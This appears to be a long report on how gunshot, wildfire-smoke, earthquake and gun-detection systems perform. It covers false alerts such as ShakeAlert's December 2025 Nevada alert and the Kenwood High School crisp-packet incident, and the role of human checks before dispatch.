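Evidence that the system reduces violence is weak. A study of 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016, summarised by Chicago's inspector general, found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. Sensors may cover only part of a county, so county totals could hide a local benefit. A study in St. Louis also found no significant reduction in crime. However, a Chicago alderman quoted in FOX Chicago's *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* said that the University of Chicago Crime Lab put the benefit at 85 lives a year. The studies and this estimate could both be right, because an ambulance can save somebody who has been shot without preventing any shootings.

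The St. Louis study also found about 30 percent fewer 911 calls about gunfire after installation, while police responses to reported gunshots rose by 80 percent. The Ford School attributes such a fall in calls to people reporting less often rather than to a sudden drop in gun crime. If so, the system weakens one of the records an agency would use to evaluate it, so the agency should collect baseline data before the system goes live.

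Alerts may also change how officers behave, which a count of wasted trips would not measure. Chicago's inspector general read a random sample of 72 reports of police stops that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match a particular alert by number. In ten of them, officers cited the general frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for stopping or searching somebody. One of the ten stops led to an arrest.

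Before launch, while nobody yet depends on the system, an agency should write down stop conditions based on these measurements. It might agree to withdraw the system if, after six months, confirmed alerts are below a set share, other emergency calls wait more than a minute longer, or known misses exceed one in five. New York's auditors advised the police not to renew their ShotSpotter contract without a fuller evaluation, when it had almost six months left. The police answered that there was no time for one and that dropping ShotSpotter might endanger the public. If the system repeatedly missed its target in a borough, the contract's penalty was a refund of two weeks' fees for that borough. False alarms did not trigger the penalty.

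### Testing again after a change

SoundThinking moved and replaced sensors in Harlem, and from January to June 2023 all five boroughs scored above 90 percent under the contract formula. That score can rise because the sensors detect gunfire better or simply because the system issues more alerts. Firing the same test shots at the same corners before and after the work would show whether detection had improved.

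A software change needs a different test. The agency can keep a library of recordings of both gunfire and fireworks, and play it through each new version to see which classifications change. A new group of reviewers should hear the same library. The agency can only run these tests if it knows that something has changed. New York's police did not know exactly where the sensors were, because the company withholds their locations, a practice that an outside privacy audit had endorsed. A vendor can keep the addresses secret and still report the date and district of every change.

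### Renewals, and Chicago's second trial

Cities still disagree about ShotSpotter. SoundThinking reported that the system went live in ten new cities during 2025. Detroit's council voted five to four in June 2026 to renew its contract for $2.1 million, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026). New York's comptroller refused to register another extension, citing procurement rules and missing legal approvals. Denver's contract was due to expire in 2026 with no replacement arranged.

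Chicago switched off ShotSpotter in 2024 and began looking for a replacement in 2025. In a non-binding referendum in November 2026, more than 72 percent of voters backed a return to gunshot detection. Two weeks later the council voted 43 to 7 to demand a contract within 30 days, according to CBS News' *Chicago City Council seeks to force Mayor Brandon Johnson's hand*. The mayor indicated he would wait for the results of a free pilot. The city first planned to test one company in six police districts, but every shortlisted vendor, including SoundThinking, will now take part, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. The start date and districts remained unclear.

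The pilot will show more if all the vendors' systems cover the same districts. In the period the inspector general studied, a Chicago district with sensors had about 22 alerts a month that led to a report of gun crime. At that rate, six shared districts would give each system around 130 such events a month, enough to measure its sensitivity to within about five or six percentage points. One vendor's alerts could also reveal events that another missed. If each vendor gets its own district, each system will face only about 22 events a month. Detecting 20 of them would be consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from 71 to 99 percent. The vendors' results would also not be comparable, because some districts may be noisier than others.

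## Checking each alert before sending responders

A check on an alert is most informative when it can't be wrong for the same reason as the detector. If the software on one smoke camera mistakes fog on a hillside for smoke, a camera on the next hill may show the same fog.

In the invented city, a fire alert had a 16 percent chance of being real. Suppose a second camera confirms 90 percent of real fires and 5 percent of false alarms. If the two cameras' errors are independent, an alert that the second camera confirms has a 77 percent chance of being real. But if half of the false alarms come from fog that triggers both cameras every time, the chance is only 25 percent.

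### Six ways to check an alert

The delays below are rough estimates, since they depend on staffing, terrain and distance.

| Check | What it adds | Delay | Error it can share with the detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor's analyst | A trained eye and time-lapse footage | A minute or more | Same picture, same blind spots |
| Agency's own staff | Knowledge of local roads, planned burns and past false alarms | A few minutes, longer on a busy night | Same picture, unless they consult something else |
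| Second sensor | Another angle, or heat instead of smoke | The next camera pass; satellite data can take longer | Weather that fools or blocks both |
| Phone call | A witness who can answer questions | A minute or two, if anyone answers | The witness may also mistake dust for smoke |
| Drone | A close view of a remote place | Launch and flight time | Wrong coordinates, poor visibility |
| Small first unit | People at the scene who can start work | Travel time, perhaps half an hour on mountain roads | Wrong coordinates |

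A second camera gives another view of the smoke and helps locate the fire. One camera gives only a direction, but lines drawn from two cameras cross at the smoke. *The first five minutes* (Mori, 2026) describes software that compares camera angles in this way before it sends an alert. The article is from Microsoft, which supports California's camera network.

A satellite that measures heat should not mistake fog for fire. However, *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warns that satellite images have limited resolution, clouds can interfere and data may arrive late. An image without a hot spot is therefore weak evidence that no small fire has just started.

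If software has flagged an emergency call, the dispatcher can call back, though a caller who mistook steam for smoke will probably repeat the mistake. A camera alert has no caller, so the dispatcher needs the number of a ranger or farmer nearby who can check for a fire. Drones could do this instead, but according to GAO, in May 2025 US agencies were still exploring their use at suspected fires. Tests had not resolved concerns about flight range and drones crashing in smoke.

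A crew on the ground can usually tell whether an alert is real, provided it goes to the right place. If the coordinates are off by one ridge, the crew may find nothing and wrongly report a false alarm. Sending a first unit is a poor way to check an alert about a suspected gunman, because the check should reduce the risks of an armed response, and that unit is already an armed response.

The fire engine can also leave while somebody checks the alert, and turn back if there is no fire. The earlier fire example counted a needless trip as a loss of 1 and a delay as a loss of 2. The expected loss was 0.84 for sending the engine at once and 0.37 for checking first. If recalling the engine after a few minutes counts as a loss of 0.2, sending it during the check has an expected loss of about 0.22, assuming that the check is always right. The advantage shrinks when the engine is the last one available.

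### What a smoke camera compares, and what fools it

ALERTCalifornia, a network run by the University of California San Diego, has cameras on peaks and hilltops across the state. Each camera turns a full circle every two minutes, taking 12 photos. Machine-learning software from DigitalPath searches the images for changes that look like a plume of smoke. Pano AI, a San Francisco company that sells a similar service, also uses machine learning and takes a full panorama every minute. Some other camera systems follow fixed rules, such as flagging any sudden change in brightness, and these can be oversensitive.

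Comparing a picture with an earlier one helps the software ignore a pale rock that is always there. It also makes faint smoke easier to find, as the tests in *AI4Fire* showed.

But clouds, fog and dust also move. DigitalPath had to train its software not to report steam from the Geysers, a geothermal field north of San Francisco, according to Government Technology's *AI Cameras Are Spotting California Wildfires Before Humans Call 911* (2025). Pano's software once flagged a snow blower on a Colorado mountain. In Sandireddy's tests, the detectors raised false alarms over a forest in fog and a warm lamp on a bedroom wall.

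Other alerts show real smoke from a factory or a planned burn, which needs no fire engine. Looking harder at the picture won't help much in these cases, but a list of the day's burn permits might.

Even a careful reviewer sometimes cannot tell whether an image shows smoke. Several of the false alarms that Sandireddy counted came from small spots near the horizon on hillside cameras, and he could not tell whether some were distant smoke that nobody had labelled. The reviewer then needs the next image, a closer view or another sensor.

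Waiting for the next image sets a minimum delay before an alert can be confirmed. *360-Degree, AI-Based Imaging for Wildfire Situational and Locational Awareness* (2022), a report from EPRI, an electricity industry research institute, describes the fastest possible case for Pano. One rotation shows no smoke, the next shows smoke a minute later, and an analyst confirms it on the rotation after that. A confirmed detection therefore comes at least two minutes after the last smoke-free image.

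### Who looks at the picture, and who sends the crew

California's state firefighting agency, Cal Fire, checks the alerts itself. The software draws a red box around the suspected smoke, and the alert includes an estimated location and a percentage of certainty, according to the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. The alert goes to dispatch centres and regional intelligence centres. KESQ's *How firefighters are leveraging artificial intelligence technology to detect wildfires faster* describes how staff there zoom in on the box, then use other cameras, heat-detecting satellites and people on the ground to judge whether the fire is real. In KTVU's *Cal Fire tests AI program for fighting wildfires*, a Cal Fire chief says that a trained fire captain or communications operator decides whether to send crews.

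Shortly before 3 a.m. one night in August 2023, this process sent a battalion chief in San Diego County a text message saying that someone had already confirmed the anomaly. Crews set out within minutes and stopped the fire at about ten feet by ten feet. The chief told the Los Angeles Times that without the alert, nobody would have known about the fire until morning (*As California fires worsen, can AI come to the rescue?*, 2023).

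Analysts at Pano's round-the-clock centre review every alert and discard those they think are false. The customer then decides what to send. The Spokesman-Review reports that dispatchers in Washington state treat a camera alert like a fire reported by phone, and that an official looks at the camera view to verify it. Pano's review spares a small agency a lot of work at night, but Pano's log is the only record of what its analysts discarded.

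Idaho's network also uses an outside reviewer, who works in a California centre and checks each flagged image before alerting Idaho's fire managers. Those managers may know about a logging crew or a planned burn that the reviewer does not. In Jackson Hole, Wyoming, a person at a dispatch centre verifies alerts from two cameras before notifying responders. ALERTWest supplies those cameras and also serves Idaho.

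Jackson Hole had received one alert when Wyoming Public Media's *AI wildfire detection cameras in Jackson act as modern fire towers* reported on the cameras. The alert was for a real grass fire and came one minute before the 911 call. The department's deputy chief found the lack of false alarms encouraging, but a single correct alert is compatible with a true precision anywhere from 2.5 to 100 percent. The short lead is unsurprising because the department put the cameras near the town, where residents can see smoke and call 911.

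### What the published numbers count

The Associated Press's *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection* and KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026) give the most widely quoted figures:

| Figure | Source of the figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 1,240 cameras | News report on ALERTCalifornia | Equipment |
| 915 fires in 2025 | Cal Fire | Fires that the cameras detected before the public reported them |
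| 725 US fires in 2025 | Pano AI | Fires that its technology detected |
| 45 minutes | Arizona Public Service, an electricity company and Pano customer | Average lead over the first 911 call |

These figures leave out the fires that the cameras missed, so we can't use them to calculate sensitivity. They also leave out false alarms, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate. A network that detected 915 fires early could have raised 100 or 100,000 false alarms that year.

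Cal Fire's figures for 2024 are more informative because they include the total number of fires. The agency recorded 7,553 wildfires in its jurisdiction, and the cameras detected 1,668 of them, or 22 percent. They detected 636 before the first 911 call, which is 38 percent of the fires they detected but only 8 percent of all the fires. Cal Fire still learned of most fires in other ways. These percentages don't measure how often the software detects smoke that is in a camera's view, because some fires start in canyons that no camera can see.

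Early detections rose by 44 percent, from 636 in 2024 to 915 in 2025. Better software could explain this, but so could more fires or more cameras. Security Today (2026) gives a Cal Fire figure of about 3,600 incidents in a recent 12-month period, more than half of them detected before any 911 call. That would make over 1,800 early detections, roughly twice the 2025 count. The two counts may cover different periods or define an incident differently, so combining them would be unwise.

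The closest thing to a precision figure, meaning the share of alerts that were real fires, comes from California's first two months with the software, in 2023. The Los Angeles Times reported that 128 alerts arrived before any 911 call, and that Cal Fire confirmed 77 of them (60 percent) as fires. The figure excludes alerts that came after a call. Mori cites the 77 confirmed fires but not the 128 alerts.

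Reports differ on how many fires Idaho's AI cameras have caught. In Boise State Public Radio's *In Idaho’s remote landscapes, AI powered cameras keep watch for wildfires*, a local fire warden said the cameras caught no fires in their first year and six early ones the previous summer. *Advances in AI cameras help catch wildfires faster* (Paterson, 2025) quotes a state official who said they had detected "dozens" that year. The two may have meant different areas or years, or the warden may have counted only fires that the cameras found first.

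Arizona's 45 minutes is an average, which a few long lead times can dominate. For example, four fires with lead times of 1, 2, 5 and 172 minutes average 45. A median would be more useful, along with the number of fires for which the 911 call came first. The calculation also needs a rule for fires that nobody phoned in, which may be where the cameras help most.

### Tests by people other than the vendor

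GAO concluded in 2025 that researchers were still assessing how well wildfire detection technologies work. EPRI's 2021 pilot of Pano's system is useful but not independent, because Pano took part alongside two electricity companies. The pilot included test fires, so the team had a list of real fires that didn't depend on the cameras. The system detected 60 percent of these fires within four minutes of visible smoke and 85 percent within ten. It detected the remaining 15 percent later or not at all.

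More than 90 percent of the 50-odd alerts that Pano sent to the companies were correct. Analysts had reviewed these alerts first, so the figure doesn't measure the software alone. The false-positive rate fell from about 1.6 percent in late July to 0.37 percent in early October. EPRI credits software improvements, though the change of season may also have contributed. If 0.37 percent is a share of panoramas, each camera station would still produce about five false positives a day for the analysts to remove.

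*Image-based Early Detection System for Wildfires* (2022) reports a field test of another detector, run by its developers. Over two months, the detector caught all 869 smoke events, 60.5 percent of them within a minute, and was on average almost three minutes faster than a human operator. It missed none partly because the test also counted detections that took more than five minutes. On single validation images, it found 89.6 percent of the smoke, with a precision of 82.9 percent. Those figures imply that about 29 percent of the images contained smoke, far more than a mountaintop camera would normally capture, so precision in ordinary use would be much lower.

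A stronger design tests competing systems on the same landscape. In 2022 the Canadian forestry research organisation FPInnovations worked with Alberta's wildfire agency to compare six commercial systems on one lookout tower near Slave Lake during the fire season. A year earlier, seven vendors ran their software on images from Alberta's existing cameras for a week, according to FPInnovations' *Understanding how well current detection technology uses imagery from existing cameras* (2021). Buyers should check the full reports for the scores, and check whether Alberta's weather and terrain resemble their own.

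People in lookout towers are also a fair comparison for cameras. FPInnovations' *The faster (the response) the better* says that staffed lookouts find fires effectively and accurately estimate their size, distance and rate of spread. Canadian provinces closed many towers partly because of maintenance costs and changing labour standards, so the closures don't prove that cameras detect fires better.

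*Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026) estimated how many fires ALERTCalifornia's cameras could see by mapping 817 California fires from 2024 against the cameras. It found that 49.8 percent of the fires were within 10 kilometres of a camera and 92.8 percent were within 32 kilometres. These are upper bounds on detection, because the model assumes that a camera detects every fire within its range. Cal Fire's 22 percent covers a much larger set of fires, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the cameras miss many fires within range.

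Idaho paid $150,000 for a year of satellite wildfire detection and plans to compare the satellite notifications with those from the cameras and from reports to dispatch, according to Gov1's *Idaho rolls out statewide satellite wildfire detection pilot*. To estimate the fires that all three methods miss, the state would also have to include fires that crews or aircraft found later.

### After the fire is confirmed

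When a detection is correct, officials still have to decide what to do next. Patrick Roberts, who led the RAND report *Accelerating Technological Innovation Across the U.S. Wildfire Management System* (Roberts, Schmid and colleagues, 2026), described the choice to the Associated Press: "Do you send help right away? Do you monitor?" Officials must also decide where to send help and whether to evacuate anyone, and they can't decide either from the smoke alone.

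Two smoke plumes can look equally convincing but need different responses. An evacuation may have to start before the first engine arrives if a plume rises beside a village in a strong wind, while fire managers may prefer to watch a fire far from any home. Mark Kreider, a researcher with the US Forest Service, told Boise State Public Radio that burned ground can help stop later fires, though managers have to weigh that against the immediate risk.

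The EPRI pilot similarly found that electricity companies needed maps of their equipment alongside each confirmed fire to decide whether to keep watching or switch off a circuit. Some of the necessary facts may not be in any database. In *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026), Jason Fallon, an intelligence chief at the US Wildland Fire Service, said a model might lack the information that the people at the end of a road have no car.

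## Warnings sent with no time for a human check

Software sends earthquake warnings without a human check because a two-minute delay would make them useless to nearly everyone who needs them. A fire dispatcher, by contrast, can often take two minutes to look at a second camera.

An earthquake produces two main kinds of wave. P waves travel through rock at roughly 6 kilometres a second, while S waves travel at about 3.5 but are stronger and do more of the damage. Sensors near the epicentre, the point on the surface above where the rupture starts, detect the P waves, and an electronic message then overtakes the S waves.

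Suppose software issues an alert six seconds after an earthquake starts, and phones receive it three seconds later. The S waves take 20 seconds to reach a city 70 kilometres away, so people there get 11 seconds of warning. People within about 30 kilometres of the earthquake get none, although the shaking is usually strongest there. If a reviewer spent a minute checking the alert before it was sent, the S waves would travel about 240 kilometres before any phone received it.

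Even 11 seconds may be too short for some people to protect themselves. In *ShakeAlert Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes*, McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues (2025) expect people to need 5 to 15 seconds to drop to the floor, get under cover and hold on, which is the recommended action in most cases.

### From the first tremor to the phone

The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system for California, Oregon and Washington. Its software processes data from seismometers and satellite-positioning stations, and three programs estimate the earthquake's location and size. EPIC uses the first few seconds of P waves, FinDer traces a growing rupture from the pattern of peak shaking, and GFAST measures how far the ground has moved. Other software combines their estimates and predicts the shaking across the region. A decision program issues a message if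 the results pass set thresholds.

Magnitude describes the size of the whole earthquake, while intensity describes the shaking at one place. On the Modified Mercalli scale of intensity, 3 is weak, 5 is moderate and 6 is strong. USGS and the state emergency agencies set the minimum thresholds for each kind of delivery, and these are the ones in wide use:

| Phone alert | Minimum estimated magnitude | Area alerted, by predicted intensity |
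| --- | --- | --- |
| Wireless Emergency Alert, the government's broadcast to phones | 5.0 | 4 and above |
| MyShake app | 4.5 | 3 and above |
| Android "Be Aware", an ordinary notification | 4.5 | 3 and above |
| Android "Take Action", a loud alarm that fills the screen | 4.5 | 5 and above |

Alerts arrive in less than a second over the fastest internet connections and in two to five seconds through the MyShake app. In a 2019 test, Wireless Emergency Alerts took from four seconds to tens of seconds to arrive.

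Scientists wrote the formulas and conditions that ShakeAlert's programs apply. They fitted some of the formulas to past earthquakes, but the programs are closer to fixed rules than to the trained image models in smoke cameras.

Google also runs its own detection system in countries outside the ShakeAlert area. An Android phone that is charging and lying still can detect sudden shaking with its accelerometer, the sensor used to rotate the screen. Google's server then looks for the pattern of reports an earthquake would produce. This too appears to be a set of fixed rules, but it is hard for outsiders to check because, as TechSpot notes, the algorithms are proprietary. Google's own account, *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025), describes the system as "constantly learning", but the best-documented improvements are changes engineers made to its settings. Researchers have trained earthquake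 detectors for phones on data, as in *Earthquake Event Recognition on Smartphones Based on Neural Network Models*.

### The false alert of December 2025

At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, although no earthquake had happened. The alert went out through Wireless Emergency Alert, MyShake and phone operating systems, according to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). Phones sounded in eastern California, around Sacramento and in the San Francisco Bay Area, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported.

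The system's chief scientist explained in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) that the staff who monitor it round the clock checked the data only after the alert had gone out. Reports disagree about how quickly they withdrew it. Fang (2025), in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*, reports that the alert was cancelled several minutes after it went out, while FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* gives roughly an hour. The reports may refer to different steps, since USGS both posted a public cancellation and removed the earthquake from its website.

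ShakeAlert needs data from at least four sensors before it sends an alert, and that morning it had five. USGS found that faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres had corrupted the readings from three of them. The fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a town, had picked up local noise. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reports a preliminary finding that a faulty power system at one Nevada station had contributed. The software should have discarded the bad data but did not.

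Three of the five sensors whose readings seemed to agree were wrong for the same reason. Counting them as one would have left three independent signals, below the minimum of four.

Stations that share a link are far more likely to give false readings at the same time. Suppose each of four stations gives a false reading during one second in 10,000. If their faults are independent, all four will coincide about once in 300 million years. If three share a link that fails just as often, a link failure will coincide with a fault at the fourth station about once in three years. Requiring four stations on separate links would prevent many such errors, but in areas with few stations the software might have to wait for the waves to reach a more distant one.

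The software could have delayed alerts to distant areas such as the Bay Area until more stations registered shaking. The Bay Area is about 290 kilometres from the supposed epicentre, so S waves would have needed more than 80 seconds to get there, and a real earthquake of that size would have shaken more stations along the way. Since 2024, ShakeAlert has had a procedure called Alert Pause, which gives up some speed for better accuracy at greater distances, but the false alert still reached San Francisco.

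Operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations after the error. Five members of Congress asked USGS what safeguards it had for checking anomalous readings before alerting the public (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). In January 2026, USGS acknowledged that its safeguards had been insufficient and said it was still working on changes to how the software recognises false triggers.

Disconnecting stations is also risky. In April 2026 a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck the same Nevada county and set off a ShakeAlert notification, according to ECNS's *5.7 magnitude earthquake hits U.S. state Nevada* (2026). Without nearby stations, that alert might have come later or not at all. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Earthquake early warning system coming to Nevada* (2026) describes a joint plan with USGS to extend ShakeAlert to the state, which would require more stations.

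ShakeAlert's overall record is good. KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* quotes a count of more than 170 real alerts since 2019, and USGS's operations lead called this false alert the first with no earthquake behind it. That is a precision of over 99 percent, but the count includes alerts that reached too many people. *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (Palma, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the software overestimated the size of a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in northern California and alerted people in Reno, more than 180 miles away.

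### The alerts Android phones did not get in Turkey

Underestimating an earthquake can be far more dangerous than sending a false alarm. On 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Turkey at 4:17 a.m., and one of magnitude 7.5 followed later that day. The two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people.

Google's first estimate for the magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Turkey was 4.5, and the estimate never rose above 4.9, according to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*. The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so a 7.8 earthquake releases roughly 22,000 times as much energy as a 4.9.

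BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that the system therefore sent only 469 Take Action alerts, although ten million people were close enough to the epicentre to receive one. About half a million people got Be Aware notifications, which don't override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting and would have woken few of those asleep. For the second earthquake, the magnitude estimate reached 6.3, and the system sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and just under four million Be Aware notifications.

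Google's researchers explained the failure in *Science* in 2025. The algorithm had monitored the earthquake for only ten seconds, which was too short to follow such a large rupture. Some noisy phones had also triggered late and distorted the estimate. The revised version monitors for 30 seconds and selects phones by their noise level. Be Aware notifications no longer make phones vibrate, because a vibrating phone cannot measure an earthquake accurately.

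When the researchers reran the magnitude 7.8 earthquake with the revised algorithm, it estimated a magnitude of 4.6 after 6.3 seconds and 7.4 after 24 seconds. The simulated system sent ten million Take Action alerts, with up to 35 seconds of warning, and 67 million Be Aware notifications. At 24 seconds, though, S waves would already have travelled more than 80 kilometres, so the 7.4 estimate would come too late for the people nearest the epicentre.

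The rerun is also weak evidence of how well the system would perform in the next earthquake, because the researchers already knew what had gone wrong in this one. But it does suggest that the phones had recorded enough data to support a much better warning. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*, a study of the Earthquake Network app's separate phone network in the same earthquake, suggests the same.

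A magnitude 6.2 earthquake in the Sea of Marmara in April 2025 was a harder test because nobody knew the result beforehand. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google's own researchers, reports that Android's alert system detected the earthquake in 5.31 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users. The study calculates that Be Aware alerts covered 90 percent of the people in the shaken area before the shaking arrived, but this assumes that everybody there had an Android phone online. Only 50.5 percent of the users who answered a survey in the alert said that it had come before the shaking, though the respondents were self-selected and some may have misremembered.

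Take Action alerts did far worse. They covered about 1 percent of the some 8 million people who experienced intensity 5 or more, and they arrived 7 to 18 seconds after that shaking had begun. The final magnitude estimate was 6.04, only slightly too low, but the predicted area of moderate shaking was too small. Most of the 8 million had received a Be Aware notification. The earthquake struck at lunchtime, and Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that at night those notifications would not have woken most people.

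Google told the BBC in 2023 that the system had "performed well" in Turkey, but its researchers did not publish what had gone wrong until more than two years later. For ShakeAlert, people review a performance summary for every earthquake that it estimates at magnitude 4.0 or above, and USGS publishes the summary. Prompt publication of how a system performed matters more when nobody can check its alerts before they are sent.

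### What replaces the reviewer

People make most decisions about automatic earthquake warnings before the earthquake. When officials choose a threshold, they decide how many needless alerts to accept for a longer warning. McGuire and colleagues found that raising the minimum magnitude to about 5.5 would not harm performance in large earthquakes, but raising the intensity threshold from 4 to 5 would cut warning times sharply. In the Marmara results, alerts were likewise timely at intensity 3 and late at intensity 5.

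A magnitude threshold mainly stops false alerts for small earthquakes. In March 2026, USGS's automatic detection system reported several nonexistent earthquakes of magnitude 3.2 to 3.8, but no loud phone alarms went out, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). The false Nevada earthquake was reported at magnitude 5.9, which would have exceeded even the higher minimum of 5.5.

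Before releasing a new version of its software, ShakeAlert's developers replay recordings of past earthquakes through it. They then run it on live data for at least two weeks on separate test machines, a form of silent running described in *Earthquake Early Warning Testing* (Smith, Graves and McGuire, 2026). Two weeks is long enough to reveal frequent faults but may miss rare ones. ShakeAlert had operated publicly for just over six years before it first sent an alert with no earthquake. The developers therefore also replay anomalous signals, as *APPLES-to-APPLES* (Cochran, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) explains. The readings from 4 December would be an obvious addition to those signals.

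Replay tests also have limits. Large earthquakes are rare on the US West Coast, so the tests also use recordings from Japan. Lux, Henson and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Detections by Reducing Problematic Triggers* that many recordings come from station networks unlike today's, so they used five simulated magnitude 7 earthquakes on the Hayward fault near San Francisco instead.

ShakeAlert's early tests also had the wrong focus, concentrating on moderate earthquakes and on avoiding false alerts. When a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near Ridgecrest, California, in July 2019, only 25 to 30 percent of the places with intensity 6 shaking could have received a usable warning, and no recorded site with intensity 7 or more could have. The software gave too much weight to EPIC's estimate from the first few seconds, and Google's software had a similar problem in Turkey. USGS has since added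 tests that reward long warnings before strong shaking.

In the magnitude 7.0 Cape Mendocino earthquake of December 2024, the maximum warning times before potentially damaging shaking were 5 to 55 seconds. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) also lists the handling of spurious triggers among the problems the earthquake exposed. A year after the earthquake, such triggers caused the Nevada alert.

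Cancelling an alert comes too late to stop people from taking cover, but it can stop a school from evacuating or a television station from reporting an earthquake that never happened. KTVU, a Bay Area station, had reported the nonexistent Nevada earthquake before the alert was cancelled.

The strongest safeguard is that responding to a false alarm does little harm. If taking cover needlessly counts as a loss of 1 and being caught unprepared as a loss of 1,000, taking cover is worthwhile whenever the chance that the warning is right exceeds about 0.1 percent. Similarly, slowing a train for a false alarm makes it a few minutes late. Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, told Palma that she would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered.

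Alerts can cause harm when millions of people react at once. At least 359 people in Istanbul were injured in the Marmara earthquake, mostly because of panic. Nobody has established whether the alerts contributed, or whether people would have panicked more without them.

### Armed police and evacuations

These safeguards would not be enough for sending armed police, for whom the earlier examples put the break-even probability at 17 to 50 percent. ShakeAlert's record would be well above that range, but the gun-detection software in the hypothetical bus stations would fall below it. Fully automatic dispatch would remove the company's reviewers, so only one in 44 alerts, or about 2 percent, would be a real emergency.

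Agreement between sensors would also be weaker evidence for a gun alert than for an earthquake alert. An earthquake's waves have to reach each station at a time that fits their speed, which rules out many false signals. Arrival times can't be used to check two images of an umbrella that has been mistaken for a gun. Gunshot sensors do compare arrival times, but this doesn't distinguish a firework from a pistol.

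A cancellation might not arrive in time either. New York officers reached gunshot alerts in under four minutes on average, so a correction after "several minutes" could come when they had already confronted someone. But the time officers take to travel also gives a dispatcher time to look at the live camera, whereas an earthquake leaves no time for such a check. Software could open the incident and show the dispatcher the picture immediately, while leaving her to decide whether to send armed officers.

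An evacuation order usually leaves time for a check too, and a mistaken one can put thousands of people on the road. The Cape Mendocino earthquake triggered both kinds of warning in one morning. People in the Bay Area first received a phone alert to drop, cover and hold on, and felt light shaking about a minute and a half later. Five minutes after that, they received a tsunami warning that they were in danger, but the waves barely exceeded two inches. Berkeley Science Review's *The earthquake alert and the tsunami warnings of December 5th* (2025) describes people trying to work out whether to evacuate, and a daycare centre that took its children to the roof of a parking structure.

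The case for automation is stronger on a beach close to the epicentre, where a tsunami can arrive within minutes and an unnecessary walk uphill does little harm. Officials could agree in advance on a small zone where a prediction of strong shaking triggers an immediate instruction to move to high ground. They would have time to check the first readings from the sea before ordering a whole city to evacuate.

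## False alarms: how they get through and what agencies do about them

Checking a gun alert before sending armed police helps only if the police learn the result. On 20 October 2025, officers in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed four teenagers outside their school over an alert that safety officials had correctly cancelled about 17 minutes earlier.

### Kenwood High School, minute by minute

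The county's school system has used Omnilert Gun Detect since 2023. The machine-learning software searches footage from the schools' existing cameras for guns, and Omnilert's staff review suspicious images before forwarding them. Trained school safety officials then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it. Principals receive alerts and cancellations only for their information.

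The official times come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The students added details in a complaint filed in a Maryland court on 17 November 2026, which International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* summarises. No court has ruled on these allegations.

| Time (p.m.) | Event | Account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 6:30 | Taki Allen, aged 16, and three friends wait for a lift home after football practice | Complaint |
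| Shortly before 7:04 | The software flags Allen, who is holding a crisp packet, with a confidence of 90 percent, and Omnilert's staff approve the image | Complaint |
| 7:04 | The alert goes out for review | School system |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant look at the image and cancel the alert | Both |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct | School system; the complaint adds that she sent him a screenshot |
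| 7:21 | Police dispatch officers to the school | Complaint |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon | School system |

According to the complaint, at least six police cars came. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four students to their knees, handcuffed them, and searched them and their belongings, but found no gun. One officer reportedly thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem", as quoted in The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*.

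### Where the accounts differ

The school system and the students agree that the principal's report came more than ten minutes after the cancellation. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* suggests that officials cancelled the alert after the search, which contradicts both accounts. It also says that officers searched only one of the four students. The principal's letter to families also mentions a search of one person, so the number is still in doubt, though police body cameras recorded the encounter.

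The main dispute is over what the principal knew. School officials say she did not know that the security office had cleared the incident. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says she overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated in November 2025 and gave an account closer to the school system's. The Baltimore Banner reported that the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. She told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach safety staff and hearing from police that they had cleared the school grounds. The investigators thought that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the cancellation text. This explanation is plausible, but it relies partly on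 the principal's memory. Phone records showing when she opened each message would be better evidence.

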